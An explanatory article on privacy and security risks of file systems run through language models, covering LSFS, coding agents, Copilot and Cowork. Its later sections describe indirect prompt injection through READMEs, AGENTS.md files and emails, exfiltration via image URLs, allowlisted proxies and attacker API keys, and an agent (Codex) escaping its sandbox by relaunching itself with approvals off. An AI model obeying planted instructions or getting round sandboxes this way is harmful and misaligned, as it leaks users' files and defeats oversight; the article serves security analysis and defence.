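# Security and privacy of file systems operated through language models

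## What happens to a file when a language model handles it?

In an LLM-mediated file system, a large language model (LLM), a program trained to read and write text, reads or changes stored files at a user's request. Instead of opening folders, the user types "find my tax letter and summarise it", and software turns the sentence into file operations. Research prototypes work this way, as do commercial coding tools and office suites.

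A language model that handles files still relies on an ordinary file system, the part of an operating system that stores data under names, arranges the names in folders and tracks where each file sits on the disk. The file system also holds permissions, the rules on which user may read, change or delete which file. The operating system mostly checks permissions against the account a program runs under, not the program's purpose. If Alice can open her tax letter, a photo editor or LLM tool that she starts usually can too.

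A language model never reads or writes files on disk directly. It receives a prompt, which is all the text it gets for one response, including instructions and file contents, and returns more text. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Before a model can summarise a letter, another program has to read the letter and copy its text into the prompt. Mixing instructions and file contents in this way can allow indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in the content it reads as if the user had given them.

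### The tax letter in a semantic file system

The LLM-based Semantic File System (LSFS) is a good worked example because its designers published the whole design. *From Commands to Prompts* (Shi, Mei and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes LSFS as a layer on top of an ordinary file system. The *Storage* documentation for AIOS, an experimental operating system for LLM-based software, lists LSFS as the default storage manager. Searching files by meaning is an older idea, and Gifford and colleagues proposed a "semantic file system" in 1991. LSFS adds an LLM that interprets the request and writes the answer.

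The request goes first to the parser, which sends the user's sentence to a model along with a description of the operations LSFS offers. The model returns an API call, which contains the name of one operation and the details it needs. Here the operation is "retrieve and summarise", and the detail is "tax letter". By default the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the sentence leaves the user's machine. No file text has left yet, but the request itself can reveal a good deal. The parser also makes mistakes. GPT-4o-mini got 91.3% of the retrieve-and-summarise requests right on the first attempt, and all of them after a second attempt with the failed result included in the prompt.

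LSFS then looks for the letter in its vector index, a database of embeddings used to find files by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects get similar lists. LSFS turns "tax letter" into an embedding, using a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and picks the files whose embeddings are closest to it. This search can find a letter headed "Notice of assessment" even if the letter never contains the word "tax".

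It can do so only because LSFS copied the letter before anyone asked about it. On import, LSFS reads each file, converts PDFs and Word documents to plain text, and stores the text with its embedding and details such as the date. This first copy normally stays on the user's machine, but it is stored separately from the original file, under whatever protection the database has. Even the embedding can reveal some of the text.

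The next step is retrieval, which selects stored passages and puts them into the prompt. LSFS's search operations return both the names and the contents of the best matches. AIOS's documented *sto_retrieve* call returns three documents by default, so a request for one letter may also return an accountant's invoice and a note from the bank. The user sees the list and can remove the wrong files before the process continues.

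The main transfer of data to the model happens next, when LSFS pastes the text of the remaining files into a prompt that asks for a summary. The template that Shi and colleagues print has a slot for the file's content, and no step removes the parts a summary doesn't need. With GPT-4o-mini or Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two models in their retrieval tests, the whole letter goes to a company's servers, including the name, address and tax number. The summary is another, condensed copy, which appears on the screen and in any log that the software or the provider keeps.

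Some copying happens without a request. A background program, the supervisor, scans the user's folders for changes and updates the index to match. When a file changes, the supervisor also sends the old and new text to the model and asks it to describe the change, so a user who corrects one figure in the tax letter with a normal word processor sends two versions of the letter to the model. LSFS's own editing operation also saves the earlier content in a version recorder, so a sentence the user deletes from the letter remains there. If the user asks for a link to share the letter, LSFS uploads the file to a cloud service such as Google Drive. AIOS's *sto_share* reference describes the link as a public URL that expires after seven days. Shi and colleagues write that expiry revokes the link, but they do not mention deleting the uploaded copy.

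LSFS still exposes less than feeding every file to the model and asking which one fits. Shi and colleagues used that approach as their baseline, and it did badly as the folder grew. With 120 files, Gemini 1.5 Flash found the right ones 35.2% of the time without LSFS and 92.9% with it. GPT-4o-mini improved from 63.8% to 92.9%, and its time fell from about 939 seconds to 89. They present this as a gain in accuracy and speed, but it also improves privacy, because the baseline puts all 120 files into prompts while LSFS includes only the matches.

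If the model ran on the user's own machine, the file's contents would not have to leave it. The tests of the parser included two models small enough for that, Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. At the first attempt, they parsed 86.7% and 76.7% of retrieve-and-summarise requests correctly. Shi and colleagues then left both out of the retrieval comparison because their performance was unstable. In 2024, keeping files private this way therefore meant using a less reliable model. Small models have improved a lot since then, so this result should not be used to judge current ones.

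### The same request to a local agent

LSFS gives the model a fixed set of operations. An agent, a language model that carries out a task by choosing and issuing a series of actions, is much less restricted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common coding agents work. The model issues a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file. The harness, an ordinary program, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which reads it and issues another call. A session may go through hundreds of these rounds.

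To summarize the tax letter, an agent might list the documents folder, search the files for "tax", open two or three candidates and write the summary. This version has no standing index, so it makes no copy of the letter before the request. But each result goes back into the prompt without anyone first excluding files, so the model's provider receives the file names, the matching lines and the full text of every file the agent opened, including the wrong ones.

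The agent also has wider access. Harnesses supply built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, as well as a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Through the shell, the agent can start nearly any other program on the machine. Zhong and colleagues point out that local agents run with the user's privileges, so unless something else restricts it, the agent has the same file permissions as the user.

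A "local" agent acts on the user's machine, but the model usually runs elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code, its coding agent, the program runs on the user's machine and sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted. It also saves a readable transcript of each session on the user's disk, for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume the session. Anthropic normally keeps its own records for 30 days too, but it keeps them for five years for consumers who allow it to train on their data, and some business customers can arrange for no retention. Summarizing a letter can therefore leave the letter's text both on the user's laptop and in the provider's records, with separate deletion dates. In the web version, Anthropic copies the user's whole code repository to a virtual machine in its own cloud.

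Approval requests do little to prevent this kind of copying, because they mostly guard against changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode needs the user's approval to edit a file or run a test, but not to run a built-in set of read-only commands, including the standard command for printing a file's contents. If the tax letter is in the folder where the user started the session, its text can reach the provider without an approval request.

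This matters more now that agents are used for more than programming. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* presents Cowork as a way to bring the coding agent's abilities to other office work. Dartmouth College's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* warns staff and students that the product can read, edit and delete files in any folder they connect. It advises them to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of such folders, which would rule out a tax letter.

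### The same request to a cloud office assistant

With a cloud assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the letter is on the provider's servers from the start. Microsoft builds a semantic index of each customer organisation's documents, which does the same job as LSFS's vector index. Administrators can exclude particular sites from the index but cannot switch it off. When Alice asks for her tax letter, the Office app passes the request to Copilot. Copilot searches the index and Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's products reach a customer's mail and files, then adds what it finds to the prompt and sends it to the model. The response passes through Copilot and Graph again for further processing before Alice gets her summary. The exchange stays in her chat history until she deletes it.

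LSFS and a local agent, as their designers describe them, serve one person on one machine, but Copilot draws on an index that covers a whole organisation. Software therefore has to decide at every request which results the employee may see. Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only the data that the signed-in user has permission to access. If that check fails, Alice's colleagues can read her letter, even if no data leaves the company.

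Alice's letter may also leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Copilot runs OpenAI's models inside Azure, but it can also use models from Anthropic, which since January 2026 has been a Microsoft subprocessor, a contractor bound by Microsoft's data-protection terms. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that using Anthropic's models moves customer data from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft turned these models on by default for most commercial customers, but left them off in the European Union, the countries of the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom because they fall outside its commitment to process European data in Europe. However, Microsoft says a separate setting for the Office apps is on by default for European and British customers whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026. Alice presses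 the same button in either case, and an administrator's setting determines which company's machines process her letter.

### What protection LSFS offers, and how its designers tested it

Shi and colleagues gave LSFS three safety mechanisms. A process lock keeps two programs from reading and writing the same file at once. A confirmation step asks the user, twice, to check the file before LSFS changes it. Rollback restores an earlier version, chosen by date or by the number of versions to go back. These mechanisms are sensible in a system whose delete operation, for example, accepts a keyword in place of a file name and removes the files in a folder that contain that keyword.

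The only reported measurements are for the confirmation step. Without confirmation, when LSFS had to find a file to act on, it picked the wrong one in 13% of cases with 10 files, 16.7% with 20, 15.8% with 40 and 14.8% with 120. With confirmation, the error rate was 0% at every size. The rate at which LSFS carried out potentially dangerous operations (writing, updating, deleting) without the user's confirmation also fell from 36.8% to 0%.

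The drop from 36.8% follows almost by definition, because no write can go through without a confirmation once every write requires one. The retrieval result is more informative. The search chose the wrong file about one time in seven, and a person who checked its choice caught the error every time. But that person was paying attention and knew which file was the right one. Shi and colleagues do not report how many confirmations each user faced, and people who get many requests tend to start approving them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

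The test also did not include attacks, such as a planted misleading file or an instruction hidden in a real one. The confirmation step checks only whether LSFS has found the right file, so it would not catch a hostile sentence on page two of a tax letter the user had asked for. The experiment is decent evidence that confirmation catches honest mistakes, but it provides no evidence about deliberate attacks.

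The lock and the rollback don't protect secrecy either. Rollback can restore a letter that the model has garbled, but it can't remove a copy from someone else's server. Shi and colleagues list encryption of the data passing between LSFS and the model as future work, so the published design relies on whatever protection the model's provider supplies for that data.

### Leakage, tampering and unauthorised access

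Three kinds of harm can follow from this copying and delegating. One is leakage, in which a file's contents, or information from which someone could work them out, reach a person or machine with no right to them. Security researchers call it exfiltration when an attacker deliberately moves data out of a system. Sending the letter to a model provider under terms that Alice has accepted adds places from which it can leak, but is not itself leakage.

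Tampering here means any change to a file, or to an index or other copy made from it, that the owner did not intend. This includes accidents, because a model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake harms the owner as much as an intruder who deletes it deliberately. Changes to an index are easy to overlook because the original file can be intact while the copy that the model reads is wrong.

Unauthorised access means reading or changing a file against the rules its owner or organisation has set. It often leads to leakage, but it can happen without data leaving the organisation, as when Copilot shows Alice's letter to a colleague. It can also happen when the operating system permits the access. If Alice tells an agent to stay out of her finance folder and it opens the folder anyway, it breaks her rule but not the file permissions, because it runs under her account.

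Because the model may misread a request or follow a planted one, engineers also put limits outside it:

- A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.
- Staging holds changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.
- A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.
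- Information-flow control labels data by source and secrecy, and allows or refuses actions according to the labels.

None of these limits can replace another. Staging would let Alice reject a bad edit to her letter, but it would not stop an agent from sending the text out. A trusted execution environment is meant to keep the letter from the company that runs the model, but it does not stop an agent from deleting the original.

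## How can text inside a file redirect the model that reads it?

The model receives Alice's request, her tax letter and the developer's standing instructions as text in one prompt, and it produces its next words from the whole prompt. The harness puts markers around each part, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a document's, but that training only produces a tendency. Nothing in the model checks who wrote a sentence before the sentence affects what the model does.

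Databases had a similar weakness, and engineers dealt with it by sending commands and data separately, so that a surname that looks like a command is stored as a surname. The language models in general use have no such separation. Even if they did, it's hard to say what the rule would be, because people often want a model to follow instructions in a file, as when they ask it to install a program according to its manual or work through a to-do list. Whether the model should follow an instruction in a file depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and neither may be clear from the text.

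Indirect prompt injection goes back to *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023). *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing that instructions hidden in a web page or document can take over a whole conversation with a model. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker puts text where the model will read it instead of typing to the model. Anyone who can email, share or publish a file can therefore attempt it.

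### Where the instructions can sit

Some injected text is invisible to people. A writer can set a sentence in white letters on a white page, or put it in a comment that few readers open. LSFS and many other tools convert files to plain text, which usually drops the colour and keeps the words. Alice can read her letter carefully and still miss a sentence that the model receives. Email can also carry such text, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

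An attacker can put instructions for the model in a project's documentation without hiding them. Most software projects have a README, an introductory file that usually explains how to install the program. An agent installing the program has to read the README and carry out its steps, so a step added by the attacker looks like part of the installation.

The text can even be an honest mistake that someone else later exploits. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies for llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to a code package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and put up packages that would contact their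 server when run, and the first contact came within an hour.

Instruction files have the most authority, because agents load them automatically and treat them as orders. The common format is AGENTS.md, a plain text file at the top of a project folder. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) traces it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and lists Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Claude Code among the tools that adopted it. Claude Code also has its own version, CLAUDE.md. According to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (KIberblick, 2026), Claude Code looks for these files in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above that one. An attacker who can place such a file in any of those folders doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data, because the agent is designed to follow these files.

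### How often a poisoned README works

In a March 2026 paper, Kao and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow instructions planted in README files. They collected 500 README files from public projects in five programming languages and inserted instructions to send a private file to an outsider. One person placed the text in each file's setup section, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. They then gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a machine where it could use the command line, the files and the network. For the main comparisons, they drew 200 files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results.

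An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an external server, so it failed if the agent refused, ignored the instruction or sent the wrong file. By this measure, success rates were as high as 85%. Neither the programming language nor the position of the instruction in the file made much difference.

Direct commands worked better than polite suggestions. The agent's logs indicate that it tended to skip a suggestion as optional. The kind of action mattered much more, as a smaller test with seven trials per condition showed. Kao and colleagues put the instruction either in the README itself or in a document that the agent could reach only by following one or more links. These are the numbers of successes out of seven:

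| Way of sending the file | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload to a cloud service | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy to a server from the command line | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Attach to an email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only seven trials, small differences mean little, but the email row clearly differs from the other two. Kao and colleagues think the agent had learned to treat email as risky, but not copying or uploading. If so, its safety training had covered a familiar form of leak but not leaks in general. They also recommend that agents follow no more than one level of links. Their results give little support for this limit, because an instruction one link away worked at least as well as one in the README.

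In a separate test, Kao and colleagues measured how often other models would try to comply. They used a simulated agent, so no files were sent anywhere. Some of the agent's predefined functions would have leaked private data if they had been real, and a trial counted as a success if the model called one of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Gemini Pro model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b complied in 46% to 79% of trials, with 150 trials per model. Kao and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with the 85%, because they measure attempts and the 85% measures completed thefts.

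Kao and colleagues draw a similar line between trying and succeeding when they compare whole agents. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the right file and issued the right copy command, and the attack failed only because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. They call this a gap in capability, not in security, which seems to undervalue the sandbox. The model was fooled, but the sandbox kept the file in place by blocking the kind of traffic it is meant to block.

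People did no better than the models at noticing the text. Fifteen participants from a European university each reviewed three poisoned READMEs, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. Their task was to suggest improvements in clarity, with no mention of security. The result is therefore some evidence that a developer who skims a README before handing it to an agent would miss such an instruction, but little evidence about a trained reviewer looking for attacks.

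The main weakness of these figures is their age. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-4o in 2024, so 85% is not a reliable estimate for current agents. The attack still works on newer models. In a 2026 brief, the AI Now Institute demonstrated it against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and against Codex running GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to check someone else's code library for security flaws, and text planted in the library then led the agent to run the attacker's code.

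### The file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its product had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer as it was about to install a known malicious package. According to the report, the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Most of the file read like ordinary engineering notes, but near the end were instructions for Codex to change its own settings and install the package.

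Forever Security does not know how the file got there, but it showed one way it could have. A web page can make a browser save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the page sets the file's name and contents. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), reporters at BleepingComputer tried the company's demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and displayed a notification, while Brave asked first. There is no evidence that the attacker used this method on this customer.

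The victim also has to start an agent in that folder. People do this to tidy their downloads or to work on something they have just fetched. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there.

The company then tested the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex ran the program that the file specified in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and David notes that the company ran the real package only once. Codex's sandbox blocked the network at first, but Codex got around it by starting a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval requests switched off.

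To test Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file, which nobody has found on a customer's machine. It contained instructions for the agent to change a project setting so that the agent's traffic would go to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) and KIberblick both report that this worked in about half of the tests. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. They also got their own code to run within the same session about a fifth of the time.

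The two tests used different files with different aims, and one of the files came from a real attacker, so the results don't show that Claude Code is about twice as safe as Codex. All the rates come from the company, and KIberblick points out that the report also advertises the company's product.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded publicly by 2 November. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, both companies generally advise starting agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security itself wrote that there was "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed.

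That is true of the design, but the vendors chose it. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A vendor could refuse that status to a folder that any website can write to, or ask the user again when an instruction file appears or changes. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security firm Mindgard reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could load altered project settings without new approval. It makes a similar proposal, which is to attach trust to a file's content instead of the folder's location.

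In an earlier report, from April 2026, NVIDIA described how a compromised dependency (outside code that a project relies on) could write an AGENTS.md file that makes Codex alter the project and hide the change. OpenAI replied that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised dependency. That answer is reasonable for this case because the attacker already has code running on the machine, but it doesn't apply to the Downloads folder, where an attacker may start with only a web page.

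### Injected text can change files too

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with write access damage or alter files, although people mostly discuss the technique as a way to steal data. Kao and colleagues tested instructions to delete a file from the command line, which succeeded in six of seven trials when placed directly in the README.

Changes to an agent's settings are worse in one respect because they outlast the session. The setting that Codex altered in the Downloads test applies to the whole machine, so every later session loads it, in any folder. Deleting the planted AGENTS.md doesn't undo the change. The Claude Code change has a similar effect within one project. While the connection remains redirected, the text of every file the agent reads also goes to the attacker's server.

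A model may refuse a suspicious instruction in a README, but an ordinary program carries out the instructions in a settings file it loads. Datadog Security Labs describes three malicious packages that installed start-up hooks in Claude Code. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session, so the attacker's code ran each time someone reopened the project. Google Cloud reports a project configuration file that made a code editor download and run a program when the user opened the folder. Security scanners failed to flag it for several days, and Google's analysts linked it to a known attacker group.

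In those two cases the attackers distributed the settings themselves, without using a model. An agent with permission to write to the same places could add such settings for them if a paragraph of text instructed it to. Codex now requires users to review hooks before they run, which blocks one way of carrying out this attack.

An injected agent can also write new instructions for later agents to read. NVIDIA's case partly works this way, since hostile code wrote the AGENTS.md file. Planted text can also carry forward through an agent's stored memory or a vector index.

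### Can training or a classifier stop it?

Developers have two main ways to protect the model from planted instructions. They can train it on examples that contain such instructions, so that it learns to ignore them. Or they can screen incoming text with a classifier, a second model or set of rules that flags anything that looks like an attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cites examples of two kinds of defence against prompt injection. The first kind includes Jatmo, which fine-tunes a model for a single task. A model that has learned only to summarise is unlikely to do anything else, whatever a document contains. This suits a summarising tool but not an agent that people use because it does what they ask. The second kind includes ProtectAI's classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection.

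Kao and colleagues tested 12 scanners from ProtectAI's LLM Guard toolkit and six detectors based on large models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on poisoned READMEs, READMEs that linked to the attack, and clean ones. Neither group detected the attacks reliably without raising too many false alarms on clean files. One scanner, for example, blocks executable code, which installation guides are full of. The harder problem is that "copy the configuration to the team's server" is good advice in one company and theft in another, depending on who owns the server, and a classifier can't determine that from the sentence.

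False alarms can cause approval fatigue even when each one is harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of clean files would interrupt an agent ten times in a job that involves 200 of them.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers usually test a new defence against prompt injection on a fixed collection of known attacks and report that few succeed. A real attacker knows or guesses what the defence is and keeps rewriting the text until something gets through. The paper found that these stronger, adaptive attacks bypass such defences. A review of 78 studies from January 2026 also found that adaptive attacks can get past many published defences, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of the risk.

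OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to resist injection, but in the October 2026 figures one attacker's file still worked on Codex more than 90% of the time. The rate for Claude Code was lower, at 50%, but training doesn't account for all of its resistance. According to KIberblick, Claude Code often declines to make that change of settings and normally needs the user's approval for it, so some of the protection comes from the approval step. Instruction files are also a hard case for training, because the model has to obey most of them. The rates for an injected sentence in a tax letter could be much lower.

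Suppose, then, that better training and classifiers together cut the success rate to 1% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Each time an agent reads a poisoned file counts as one attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An attacker can send out hundreds of files for almost nothing, and one success is enough for a leak because nobody can take back leaked text.

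The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. The same text sent to the same model tends to give the same result. In the extreme case, one text in a hundred works every time and the rest never do, so an attacker who sends a single text 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who varies the text and learns from the failures can do better than 63%.

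If the agents of 10,000 employees at a large organisation each read one poisoned file, a 1% success rate means 100 successful attacks on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence between attempts affects how the successes cluster. They may come steadily, or there may be none for months and then many in one day, when somebody finds a text that works.

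## How do file contents reach an attacker?

A planted instruction can't steal a file by itself. The model also needs access to the file and some way to get the text to the attacker. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", made this into a simple test. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal data from any system that combines three things:

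- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Most file assistants meet the first two conditions by design, because people want help with their own documents and with documents that others send them. The third is easy to overlook because a model can meet it without an email or upload tool, by putting data in a web address. If a chat window loads an image from the attacker's server, and the image's address ends with Alice's tax number, the number ends up in the server's log even if no image comes back. A link containing the number works the same way if Alice clicks it.

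Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives a shorter test: the model can read content from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could harm the user. This version also covers harm other than data theft, such as an unwanted bank transfer. Willison's version is more useful for stolen files because it separates reading a secret from sending it, and engineers can block the two in different places.

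Untrusted content can also come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Alongside ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send a file of login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents helps little here because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have worked, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the model's reach.

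### EchoLeak: an email and no click

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Security researchers call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, because the theft happens when they ask it an ordinary question and it retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own material.

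The attacker therefore had to get the email retrieved. Aim filled the email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each one (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information in its context. Copilot could read any mail or file the employee could open, but a single theft was limited to what Copilot had already put in the prompt or the conversation.

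*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim got past each of Microsoft's several protections. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it let Aim's email through because the email was worded as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A second filter removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing links and images. Aim used an image because the chat window loads images automatically, so nobody had to click.

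The last protection was an allowlist. Copilot's web page let the browser load images only from approved addresses, and the attacker's server was not one of them. But the list included a Microsoft Teams address with a service that would fetch content from any other address it was given. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, including the stolen text, on to the attacker. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

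Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the problem before any customers were affected and that customers did not need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

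Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a production system. This seems too strong, because Willison lists 14 earlier demonstrations against released products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. EchoLeak also appears to have been a demonstration, since nobody is known to have used it on a real victim. Aim claims only that EchoLeak was the first zero-click vulnerability of this kind.

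### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

The SearchLeak attack (CVE-2026-42824), which the data-security company Varonis published on 15 June 2026, began with a link instead of an email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise accepted search text in its web address. Copilot treated that text as instructions, so an attacker could put a request in a link and send it to an employee. Clicking the link opened the page and ran the request under the employee's account. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag it.

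The untrusted content here was the link itself. It reached Copilot as user input, like the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise, so a filter that screens emails and documents would not have checked it.

An attacker could reach everything Copilot could find for that employee, including mail, calendar entries and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's services for personal and shared files. The attack that Varonis describes step by step takes only the subject line of one email, which can still be valuable because companies often put login codes there. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so taking a long document this way would probably require many requests.

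The attack sent the stolen text out in an image request. A Microsoft safeguard turned any image code in an answer into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The allowlist blocked the attacker's server but included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetches a picture from whatever address it is given. Bing then delivered the stolen text to the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak the year before.

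Microsoft published its record of the flaw on 4 June 2026, after fixing the problem on its servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that customers don't need to do anything and that there has been no known exploitation. Varonis doesn't say when it reported the flaw. According to Arawa's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the public record, Microsoft reserved the flaw's number on 30 April, but that isn't necessarily when it learned of the problem.

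Press reports differ on how severe SearchLeak was. Microsoft rates it "Critical" on its own scale and 6.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a score from fixed questions about a flaw. The score reflects that an attacker can work remotely, without an account and without much difficulty, but needs the victim to do something, and that the possible loss of secrecy is high. The score is not higher because SearchLeak could read files but not change them or make them unavailable.

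The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports a higher score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web checked the database's entry and found 6.5 there too. The CVSS formula gives 7.5 if you leave out the victim's click and keep the other inputs the same, so the higher figure may come from an assessment that omitted the click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives "10/10 critical", which has no basis in Microsoft's record. TechRadar may have mistaken "Critical", the top label on Microsoft's scale, for the top CVSS score.

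### Claude Cowork: out through the provider's own address

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document could make it send a user's files to an attacker. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential property records and uploads a Word document found online. The document looks like a Skill, a file of instructions that tells Claude how to do a type of task, but it also contains a planted instruction in tiny white text. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the records with the Skill, Cowork uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account without asking for approval. In the demonstration, that file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers.

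Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, and the virtual machine blocked most network traffic. One permitted address was Anthropic's API, through which programs send requests and files to Claude. Cowork could not work without it. All Anthropic customers use this address, and a secret key in each request determines which account the request belongs to. The attacker had put their own key in the document, so the upload went to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address.

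This channel transferred whole files, so it could carry far more data than an image address. PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest type of model. It also used a malicious guide for software developers to extract customer records with Opus 4.5, a larger model with better resistance to injection. PromptArmor doesn't give success rates for either model, so the tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked.

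Anthropic had known about the weakness for more than two months. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the same trick in Claude's code interpreter, which lets the chat assistant run programs. Rehberger's account is about the code interpreter, although Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, says it was about Claude Code. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document, and Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. Claude refused many versions of the instruction before Rehberger found one that worked reliably.

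Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a matter of model safety. On 30 October it reversed that decision, saying that it had closed the report by mistake and that such flaws do count as security vulnerabilities. But it didn't fix the weakness before releasing Cowork. At the release, Anthropic warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that most office workers can't be expected to recognise a prompt injection. After the disclosure, according to Apostol, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine and how it used the API.

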